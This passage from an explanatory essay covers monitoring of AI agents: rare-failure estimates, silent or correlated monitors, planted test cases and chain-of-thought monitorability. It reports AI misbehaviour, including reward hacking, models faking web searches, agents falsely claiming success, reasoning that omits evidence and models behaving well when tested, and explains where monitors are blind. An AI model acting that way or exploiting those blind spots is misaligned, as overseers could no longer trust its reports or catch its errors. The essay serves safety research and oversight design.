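where they fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten worst queries in the test. In practice, this means that $-\ln Q$ shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%, the forecast is 0.56% for the worst in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, that share was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured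 how likely the model was to produce one specific sentence, because that takes little computation, but a real user could get the same information in many other wordings.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from the model's answers alone. It studies wasteful behaviour, such as responses of 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) or more. The program starts with 1,000 artificial prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses, which sets a length threshold. It then generates variations of those prompts whose responses still exceed the threshold, keeps the longest tenth to set a higher one, and repeats this until it reaches the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of the prompts at each stage passed the next threshold, and 33.5%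 of the last group reached the target, so the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate required 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response, too few for a useful estimate.

This estimate applies only to the artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues used a second language model to help build the prompts, and replacing that model could change the results drastically. For one open model from Nvidia, the share of very long responses fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They state that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. Angell and colleagues likewise found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test and deployment queries. Better sampling can make up for a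 small test, but not for test prompts that don't represent those in real use.

OpenAI researchers addressed this by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the team later compared the rates with those in actual use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final predictions after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

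Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product.

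### Problems nobody was looking for

All of these estimates require someone to name a behaviour first. Planted test cases have the same limitation, since whoever plants a problem already knows about it. A sensitivity of 90% on planted cases may be a poor guide to how well a monitor detects failures nobody has imagined.

Suppose 80% of an agent's possible problems are of known kinds, which the monitor detects 90% of the time. The other 20% are of unknown kinds, which it detects 30% of the time, though nobody has tested it on these kinds or measured that rate. Out of 100 problems, it misses 8 of the known kinds and 14 of the unknown kinds. Its overall sensitivity is still 78%, but when it raises no alarm, nearly two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the unknown kinds.

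Williams and colleagues made an unusually explicit attempt to bound the rate of unknown kinds of misbehaviour. They used an automated audit to search about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for misbehaviour outside their 20 categories, and found no new type. By the rule of three, zero events in 700,000 conversations would give an upper bound of about 0.0004%. They claim a weaker bound of 0.003%, because they assume that the audit is reliable only for types that appear at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten unknown types. At a rate of 0.00286%, a new type would appear 20 times on average, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. With ten such types, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

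The bound still depends on the assumption that the audit finds every type that appears ten times or more, and the evidence for that is thin. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared, but this is a single, fairly common type, tested in retrospect. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence about the audit's sensitivity. If the audit were reliable only for types that appear at least 100 times, the bound would be several times higher. The bound also doesn't apply to business customers, users of OpenAI's coding agent or conversations with attached files, because the sample left them out.

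Some failures are too rare for an audit of a million simulated conversations to find reliably. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. The audit would have less than a 10% chance of including even one, but a deployed system handling a million conversations a day would produce one about every ten days.

### Whether anyone can show that a system is safe

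A developer can still offer evidence of safety, even if silence never proves anything and every test could have missed something. This reasoning would make safety impossible to demonstrate only if a sceptic demanded proof that the risk is zero. Altman and Bland agree that nobody can prove the absence of a relation, but they say researchers should look for evidence against the relation when the question is serious enough.

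Burton, writing for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane UK, explains that researchers can conclude that, for practical purposes, a treatment doesn't work when a large body of evidence from many patients shows no detectable difference. Any remaining effect would be too small to matter. The conclusion is justified because the studies would very probably have detected any larger effect.

The company could meet the same standard for its refunds. It would first decide what rate of wrong refunds it can tolerate, such as one in 10,000. Next it would plant 60 wrong refunds, as varied and realistic as possible, among those its checking program reads. If the program reports all 60, the rule of three applies to its misses as well, and the miss rate on such cases is at most about 5%. With a sensitivity of at least 95%, the company then needs about 32,000 real refunds without an alert, which takes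 a little over a month at 1,000 refunds a day. Because the argument uses two 95% bounds, the company can be at least 90% confident in the result.

This evidence counts because it could have turned out differently. The program might have missed ten of the planted refunds, or flagged a real one in the second week. An outsider can also check each part, including whether the planted refunds resembled real mistakes and whether the agent's model changed during the month. Predictions that a developer publishes before a release are useful for the same reason, even when some are wrong by a factor of 21.

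For very rare and very serious harms, the objection is largely correct as far as monitoring goes. If the company could tolerate only one disastrous payment in a billion, it would need more than three billion refunds without an alarm by the same calculation, which would take over 8,000 years at the present rate. The company would therefore have to rely on something it can check directly, such as the payment gateway's hard limit on refunds.

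## Telling a quiet model from a failing monitor

Suppose the company's monitors, which used to raise a few alerts a day, have raised none for a week. The engineer can't tell from the screen whether the agent has improved, the transcript reader has crashed, or the agent has moved to a server whose transcripts nobody collects.

| Cause of the silence | Example at the company | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
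| Nothing went wrong | The agent did its job all week | Make the other five causes unlikely |
| The monitor was down | The transcript reader crashed on Monday | A regular signal that it is running |
| Nobody recorded the activity | The agent worked on a server that keeps no transcripts | Compare the number of sessions with the number of transcripts |
| The record held no signal | The transcript shows one ordinary command, and a script behind it deletes orders | Another source, such as the database's log |
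| The monitor misread the signal | The reader took a mistaken deletion for a clean-up | Planted test cases |
| Nobody read the alert | The alert went to an engineer who was on holiday | A planted case that someone has to answer |

Missing records are easy to overlook because the monitor works normally on everything it receives. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that when OpenAI described the monitoring of its internal coding agents in 2026, less than 0.1% of the traffic was unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. OpenAI later said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and was extending the coverage. The unmonitored traffic could still carry a larger share of the risk, since people may build unusual set-ups for unusual work. The company can check its own coverage by comparing the sessions on its provider's bill with the transcripts the reader has processed.

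### An afternoon without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. No operator can watch every line and power plant at once, so FirstEnergy's computer system sounded an alarm when equipment changed state or a measurement passed its limit. According to the official investigation, *August 14th Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004), the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until they overflowed its buffers.

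The rest of the system kept collecting correct data and sending it to neighbouring organisations. Operators who knew about the failure could have checked the displays by hand. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn its operators that the alarm system had failed, so they assumed the grid was fine. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm program. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The cascade of failures started at about 16:06.

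FirstEnergy's servers automatically paged the computer staff when they failed at 14:41 and 14:54. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics reported that every expected process was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and first heard of the alarm problem at 15:42.

There were other clues. The paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a line that had shut down and come back a few minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for that line, so he dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant and missed the evidence that alarms were not reaching him.

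The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have provided a second check. It received signs of the equipment failures, but its operators missed them, partly because they had to look up which line each referred to. Its tool for estimating the state of the grid normally ran every five minutes, but an analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a fault, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. When colleagues restarted them at about 14:40, the tool failed again because it had no up-to-date status for a line in southern Ohio.

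That afternoon, a monitor failed, data were missing, warnings were misread and alerts went unread. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2003 interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, lists among the causes that FirstEnergy lacked procedures for keeping operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

### Problems that no existing monitor can see

A monitor can be running, with a complete record and an attentive engineer, and still raise no alarm because the problem doesn't change anything the monitor reads. Nagaraj and Lee prove that every violation in their model of a drifting agent belongs to one of three classes.

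| Class | When monitors can detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in attempted actions | From the first look | The agent tries to delete far more rows than usual |
| Visible only in effects | After the effects have built up | The agent corrects addresses at its usual rate, but wrongly |
| Visible in neither | Never | The agent deletes at its usual rate, but in the wrong place |

Problems that show only in their effects can take a long time to notice. Suppose the agent writes 10 wrong addresses an hour, and each hour 1% of the affected parcels come back. Because wrong addresses accumulate steadily, the total number of returns grows with the square of the elapsed time. An overseer who counts returns would see, on average, about 0.2 after two hours, 5 after ten hours and 20 after twenty. If another program repairs some addresses before the parcels leave and doesn't report it, there will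 be even fewer returns.

In the mathematics, a violation pushes the agent's risk numbers in a direction $\mu$. The matrix $H^a$ describes what the monitors read of attempted actions, $H^x$ what they read of the agent's state, and $A$ how the state returns to normal. The violation is invisible when

$$H^a\mu = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H^x A^n \mu = 0 \;\text{ for } n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The condition on $H^x$ is Kalman's test applied to a single direction. If it holds, the violation never reaches the monitored part of the state, even indirectly. Adding more monitors of the same kind then doesn't help, just as a more accurate speedometer doesn't help locate a car.

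Nagaraj and Lee's example is a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations without reading their targets. If the agent makes the same number of deletions in the main branch of the code instead of a scratch branch, the count stays the same. Even a hundred such counters would miss the change, but a single monitor that reads targets would detect it from the attempted actions.

The proof assumes that the violation changes only the average of what the monitors read. An agent that made the same number of deletions in sudden bursts would break this assumption, and a monitor that tracked timing might detect the bursts. The class also depends on who is watching. Developers who miss their code will report the deletion in the main branch, but their report does not come through the monitors. Nobody has the matrices for a real agent, so in practice a company has to go through the harms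 it fears one by one and ask which of its monitors would give a different reading.

### Five monitors that make the same mistakes

Even when monitors can all see a problem, their errors may have a common cause. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much this limits the benefit of adding monitors. If each of $N$ monitors has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, the average of their readings has variance

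$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this gives the number of independent monitors that would do equally well:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)/N}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, five monitors give $1/(0.3 + 0.14)$, or about 2.3. As $N$ grows, the second term in the denominator disappears, so no number of monitors is worth more than $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. Nagaraj and Lee's trading example needed about 34.5 looks to gather enough evidence. If that is the figure for one monitor, several monitors looking together need the following:

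| Monitors | Worth in independent monitors ($r = 0.3$) | Joint looks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Five independent monitors would need only 6.9 looks. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the true value is probably much higher among monitors that read the same log. In that case, Nagaraj and Lee write, a fifth monitor adds essentially nothing, because one falsified log misleads all five. FirstEnergy's backup server had a similar weakness. When the main server failed, the alarm program, still stalled, moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later.

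Monitors that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares a small statistical classifier with a language model judge at detecting agents that claim success on a task they have failed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41, and each caught some false successes that the other missed. (This correlation isn't the $r$ in the formula, because the scores also agree when both monitors are right.) When each flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the language model 13%. Half of the classifier's alerts were false, so the paper recommends using it to decide which runs to examine, not as a monitor that acts on its own.

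### Checking that the monitor is alive

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the messages stop, a second program alerts someone. After the blackout, the electricity industry made a similar check compulsory. NERC's reliability standard *TOP-010-1(i)* requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats as an example, and adds that the program checking the alarm processor must keep running if the processor stalls.

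A heartbeat shows only that the program is running, as FirstEnergy's diagnostics did at 15:08. Sending a test event through the whole chain is more informative. If the staff had simulated an equipment failure after the restart and asked the control room whether an alarm had sounded, they would have learned that the repair hadn't worked. Similarly, the company could insert an obviously destructive session among its AI transcripts every hour and require the engineer on duty to acknowledge the alert. This would reveal a crashed reader, a broken connection or an unread inbox, but it wouldn't show whether the reader can catch a subtle deletion.

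False alarms provide a similar test without extra work. In the invented count of 1,000 transcripts, the reader raised an alert on 65. At that rate, a working reader would go through 100 transcripts without an alert only about once in 800 tries, so a silence that long is a reason to check the reader before concluding that the agent behaved well. If a monitor almost never raises false alarms, a long silence is normal and doesn't indicate that the monitor has failed.

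### What planted cases can establish

Planted test cases go further than a heartbeat because they measure sensitivity. They can also reveal that a monitor that seems busy is useless. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test with 120 generated sets of financial audit documents, 100 with one planted error each and 20 clean. Separate checkers confirmed that every error was in its intended place, but the results for the sets with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the results for the clean ones. If the monitor really can't tell them apart, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the documents are free of errors. However, with only 20 clean sets, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and concluding that there is none would be the mistake Altman and Bland warned about.

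Good results on a few test cases leave much uncertain about how a monitor will perform. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a production agent's output for fabricated content. When its developers sabotaged the output in six ways, the monitor caught all six, and it raised no false alarms on four harmless cases. On its first day in production, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that many sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed this while the monitor was still in a trial mode in which its verdicts had no effect, and it then raised no alarms for 26 days.

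If the six cases were a random sample of real problems, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor's sensitivity was above 61%, since $0.61^6$ is about 5%. The 26 silent days put a 95% upper bound of 11% on the daily chance of an alert. Dividing 11% by 61% gives about 18%, so the monitor's record is compatible with a real problem every five or six days. Catching sixty cases, as in the refund example, would have lowered the 18% to about 11%.

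The choice of cases matters at least as much as their number. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless answer to the same request. The examples ranged from insecure code to answers that exploited a loophole in how the task was graded. Across most models, fewer misses came with more false alarms. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on 153,581 relatively easy-to-construct examples of known misbehaviour. It improved mainly on similar cases, and not reliably on unfamiliar ones.

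A company that trains and tests its monitor on the same kinds of cases can get a high score that is little evidence of how well it handles other kinds. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures performance on familiar and unfamiliar kinds separately for detectors of prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in something an agent reads. One test set contains three types of attack and another contains five different types. The alert threshold should also be tested on cases other than those used to set it. The researchers set it so that 1% of harmless outputs trigger an alert, but they used the same harmless outputs to test the detectors, which they acknowledge favours the detectors. Even at 1%, an agent that reads 20 outputs per task would trigger at least one false alarm in about 18% of its harmless tasks, if the errors were independent.

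Test cases can also show that a monitor is reading the wrong part of the record. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, a type of test adapted from the 2025 dataset DecomposedHarm. In others, the agent had met a prompt injection. The paper scored monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so a coin toss scores 0.5. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52.

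The design of the test suggests why. In the harmless transcripts, the agent also received the malicious instruction but refused it. A monitor that reads only what the user and the tools sent therefore finds the same instruction in both kinds of transcript. The difference is in what the agent did, or in Nagaraj and Lee's terms its attempted actions, which this monitor doesn't read.

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first alert came at a useful time. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and passes stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alert between these messages counts as timely, while one at message 1 has no basis yet and one at message 71 comes after the harm. On harmful goals split into small requests, the action-based monitors had an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at raising its first alert in the right interval.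 An alert at message 68 also counts as timely, though only a monitor that can block that very action could still prevent the harm.

A language model wrote most of these transcripts and simulated the tools' replies, so real sessions may look different. Pramod and colleagues expect their results to overestimate safety, since real attackers can invent methods that no benchmark contains. They also accept false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which at the company would mean about 1,000 false alerts per 10,000 sessions.

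### How often to test

A monitor that passed its test in January may have stopped working in February. Engineers of industrial safety equipment have a simple formula for this problem. A valve that should close in an emergency may be stuck for months without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it. If such hidden failures happen at a rate $\lambda$ and a test every $T$ years reveals them, the chance of a failure within one interval is about $\lambda T$. The failure starts on average halfway through the interval, so the valve is out of order for a share of the time of about

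$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a valve that averages 0.016 hidden failures a year and is tested every four years. The valve therefore spends an average of $0.016 \times 4 / 2$, or 3.2%, of the time with a hidden failure. A quicker test can reveal the types of failure that make up 0.009 of the 0.016. Adding it every three months reduces the share to 1.5%. Running it every hour would bring the share no lower than 1.4%, because only the four-yearly test reveals the remaining failures.

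The same calculation works for a monitor. Suppose the transcript reader crashes once a year, stops recognising known problems once a year, and loses access to part of the records once every five years.

| Failure of the monitor | Failures a year | Test | Interval | Share of time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops running | 1 | Heartbeat | 1 hour | 0.006% |
| No longer recognises known problems | 1 | Planted cases | 1 month | 4.2% |
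| No longer receives some records | 0.2 | Audit of coverage | 1 year | 10% |

In total, the reader has an undetected failure about 14% of the time. The rarest failure contributes most to this because the company checks for it least often. Sending a heartbeat every second would barely change the total, but planting cases every week and auditing coverage every quarter would reduce it to about 3.5%.

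The formula works only when failures are rare relative to the tests. HSE also restricts it to equipment that is needed in a real emergency at most about once a year, so that a test can reveal a failure before an emergency occurs. A transcript reader may encounter real problems every day. The 14% is still the share of time the reader is faulty, but real problems keep getting past it during that time.

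Some failures are hard to test for. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of canisters that suppress explosions, which a test would destroy. Other tests would expose workers to dangerous substances. The company's problem is milder, but it still can't let its agent send $9,000 to a stranger to find out whether the monitor raises an alarm. It has to use a copy of the system or block the payment downstream of the monitor, and either way the test leaves out part of the real chain.

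### Estimating what both monitors missed

To find problems nobody thought to plant, the company needs sources of evidence that don't depend on the monitor, such as customers' complaints, a weekly comparison of the database with its backups, or a person who reads randomly chosen sessions that raised no alerts. If two of these sources are independent, the company can also use the overlap in the problems they reveal to estimate how many both missed, as ecologists do to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

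Suppose the transcript reader catches 40 real problems in a month and an audit of the database catches 30, of which 20 are the same. The audit found 20 of the reader's 40, which suggests that it finds half of all problems. If its 30 catches are half, there are 60 problems in total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together the two sources found $40 + 30 - 20 = 50$ different problems, so they missed about 10. The estimate needs no planted cases, but somebody has to confirm that each catch is a real problem and work out which catches are of the same problem. It is also imprecise with numbers this small. The overlap could easily have been 17 or 23 by chance. An overlap of 17 would put the total at about 71, with 18 missed, and 23 would put it at about 52, with 5 missed.

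The more serious weakness is the assumption that the two sources are independent. Usually some problems are easy for both to find and others are hard for both. Imagine 100 problems, half of them easy and half hard. Each source finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 50 problems, and 41 of these are found by both. The formula gives $50 \times 50 / 41$, or about 61, although there are 100. Problems that neither source can detect don't affect the estimate. If the company's agent had also caused 40 such problems, the estimate would still be 60.

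Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, so it's best to treat the 10 missed problems as a minimum. However, the estimate will be too high if one source specialises in deletions and the other in wrong refunds, because they will catch few of the same problems.

### Fewer alerts after an upgrade

Suppose the company now upgrades the agent to a new model that the supplier advertises as safer, and alerts fall from 12 to 3 per 10,000 sessions. The drop alone doesn't confirm the supplier's claim, because the monitor's detection rate on test cases the company planted before and after the upgrade also fell, from 90% to 30%.

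If there are no false alarms, the number of alerts equals the number of real problems times the monitor's sensitivity, so dividing the number of alerts by the sensitivity gives the number of real problems.

| Per 10,000 sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 12 | 3 |
| Sensitivity on planted cases | 90% | 30% |
| Estimated real problems | 13.3 | 10 |
| Estimated problems missed | 1.3 | 7 |

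Alerts fell by 75%, but real problems fell by only 25%. The new model seems somewhat safer, but the number of uncaught problems has risen about fivefold. The company is worse off unless it repairs the monitor.

False alarms would change the estimates. If one alert per 10,000 sessions was false both before and after, the estimates become $11/0.9$, or 12.2, and $2/0.3$, or 6.7. Each false alarm distorts the result more when the monitor is less sensitive. Small counts also make the estimates less certain. If the 3 alerts come from 10,000 sessions, the data are compatible with about 2 to 29 real problems, so the new model could be more dangerous than the old one. Thirty alerts in 100,000 sessions would narrow the range to between 7 and 14 per 10,000, taking the 30% as exact.

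To repair the monitor, the engineer has to know what changed. They can find out by rerunning it on the planted transcripts from before the upgrade. If it still catches 90% of those, the monitor is as good as it was, but the new model leaves different records, perhaps because it phrases its plans differently or does more of its work inside scripts. If the monitor now catches only 30% of the old transcripts too, the monitor itself has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the language model it runs on. A company that tested only with old transcripts would have missed the first fault and believed the 75% drop was real.

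The planted cases may still be easier or harder to catch than the new model's real mistakes. Reading randomly chosen silent sessions would test the estimate directly, but with 7 missed problems per 10,000 sessions, a reviewer would have to read about 4,300 sessions for a 95% chance of finding even one. At five minutes per session, that would take nearly 360 hours.

### Stopping when the monitor goes silent

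The company can let the agent work only while the monitor's heartbeat keeps arriving. If the monitor fails and the heartbeat stops, the agent stops too. The company loses some working time, but the agent doesn't keep running unmonitored until someone notices the failure.

The company has to decide how long a silence to tolerate before stopping the agent. Suppose the heartbeat arrives once a minute and one message in 1,000 gets lost on the network. Stopping the agent at every missing message would cause about 1.4 needless stops a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would almost eliminate these stops if the losses were independent, though network faults tend to come in bursts. The agent could then work unwatched for up to three minutes, long enough to delete 1,200 orders at 400 a minute.

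Real failures of the monitor also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. HSE calls it a "spurious trip" when faulty safety equipment needlessly shuts down an industrial plant. If the monitor is down 1% of the time, the agent loses about seven hours in a 30-day month. If the agent needs five such monitors at once and they fail independently, it loses about 35 hours. Adding monitors improves detection but makes the agent less available, so a manager with a deadline will be tempted to override the rule.

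The company can extend the rule to alerts that nobody answers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (September 2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes when its monitors find something suspicious in the work of its most capable models. If staff can't clear the flag in that time, the run stops. This prevents a suspicious run from continuing indefinitely because nobody read the alert, but someone has to be available day and night to clear false alerts. OpenAI estimated that the safeguards use computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models.

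Stopping the agent when no heartbeat or reply arrives protects only against monitors that are down or alerts that nobody answers. The counters that never read the target of a deletion would still send heartbeats, so the agent would keep deleting.

Some systems can't be stopped when their monitoring fails. When FirstEnergy's alarms failed, it couldn't shut off power to northern Ohio. At 15:42 its operators decided against even a full restart of their own computer system, because they considered the grid too precarious, didn't know how long the restart would take, and would have had even fewer tools until it finished. According to NERC's report on the blackout, if they had known of the failure earlier, they could have warned the Midwest ISO and the neighbouring utilities to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely. The company running the agent can take a similar middle course. While its monitor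 is down, the agent can keep reading files and drafting changes, and the database can hold every change until the monitor is back.

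## When reasoning and test behaviour stop showing the risk

A monitor that works as well as before can still miss more problems after a model upgrade, because the new model gives it less to read. OpenAI reported such a change in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A related weakness of pre-release tests is that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

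The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how observable an AI system is through its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor.

### Why reasoning can warn earlier than actions

Three minutes before the company's agent started deleting orders, it wrote in its chain of thought that the orders table looked like test data. If a monitor had raised an alert on that sentence at 14:02, the engineer, who took six minutes to react, would have stopped the deletions at 14:08, after 1,200 orders instead of 2,800.

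*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose writers include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, argues for monitoring a model's chain of thought. It argues that models have to reason in writing on hard tasks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through the layers in one direction. The model can bring a result from a later layer back to an earlier one only by writing it down and reading it again, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. Models often reason in writing on easier tasks too, although they don't need to.

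The argument from necessity is the stronger one because it doesn't depend on a habit that training could change. But a model that must write out some of its reasoning could perhaps still omit the incriminating part, and people must be able to understand what it writes. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn to write from human language. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have often revealed it by writing phrases such as "Let's hack". Nobody knows how often they wrote these phrases out of necessity and how often out of habit.

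Suppose the agent's only written reasoning before a deletion is "The user wants a tidy database." The agent may have no harmful plan. Alternatively, it may have done the relevant computation in its activations, or needed hardly any, since deleting a table takes one command. It may also sincerely mistake live orders for test data, in which case the monitor has to detect a false belief rather than bad intent. Korbak and colleagues warn that where a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring it "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

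*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates a missing signal from a monitor that fails to read it. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought and $O$ the model's answer or action. The central quantity is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Z;O \mid X)$$

which measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the action beyond what the prompt already reveals. Suppose that, given a certain prompt, the agent deletes the table in 10% of runs. If it writes "this looks like test data" in exactly those runs, the text settles the question and $I$ is about 0.47 bits, the whole of the uncertainty. If it writes the same bland sentence in every run, $I$ is zero and even an ideal reader can't predict the deletion from it. A better monitor helps only when $I$ is above zero and the present monitor isn't using all of it.

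Developers can lose this information without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues list several ways, all connected with how they build and train models:

- more reinforcement learning, which rewards results and gives the model no reason to keep its text readable
- rewards for reasoning that is short or looks good
- rewards for pleasing final answers, because the same parameters also produce the reasoning
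- new designs that reason in activations instead of text

OpenAI's finding about penalising "bad thoughts" concerns rewards for how the reasoning looks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that rewards that don't match what the developer wanted can also make reasoning harder to monitor. Monitorability can fall even when nobody trains for concealment. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), models trained on maths reasoning rewritten in a particular style disclosed less of their own accord, but side tasks that needed a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor. This is what one would expect if reasoning that models disclose out of habit is more easily lost than reasoning they need to write out to do the task.

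### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

Guan and other OpenAI researchers published a set of tests for this in December 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The testers then compare the monitor's answer with the truth, which they know independently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of test:

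| Type | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change made by the testers influenced the answer | A hint added to the question |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The theorem it used to solve a maths problem |
| Outcome property | Whether the result has a certain property | Code that games the grading |

The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same metric and defines it as sensitivity multiplied by specificity, where specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. The company's transcript reader, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would score $0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and a coin toss scores 0.25.

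*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises the result as showing that most frontier models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In the tests, monitors did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The scores come from tasks on which the testers could establish the truth, so they help compare models but do not estimate a monitor's sensitivity in deployment. Korbak and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody knows what level of monitorability is enough.

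A second measurement, controllability, looked reassuring in early 2026. It is the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about its own reasoning text, such as writing it all in lower case. A model that can't shape this text on request would probably also struggle to disguise it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability in March. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time with reasoning of 10,000 characters, and most of the models tested stayed below 10%. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold, which suggested that ordinary training would keep the problem small.

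### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, this was not true of OpenAI's newest model, Astra. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the pattern in March. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and is still looking for the cause.

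Controllability is a capability that a model may never use. The tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* more directly measure what a monitor will see, and Astra also scored lower than Sol on these at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from shorter text that left out or weakened the evidence, and Astra more often wrote almost nothing. With longer reasoning the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two groups of tasks. In those tasks, changes made by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning appeared unrelated to the changes, so a monitor reading it would have no reason to raise an alert.

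Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that some of this gain isn't real progress, because in one task Astra was worse at hiding a violation, and in others the monitor had misjudged Sol. Monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's do when Astra is in service, generally did worse.

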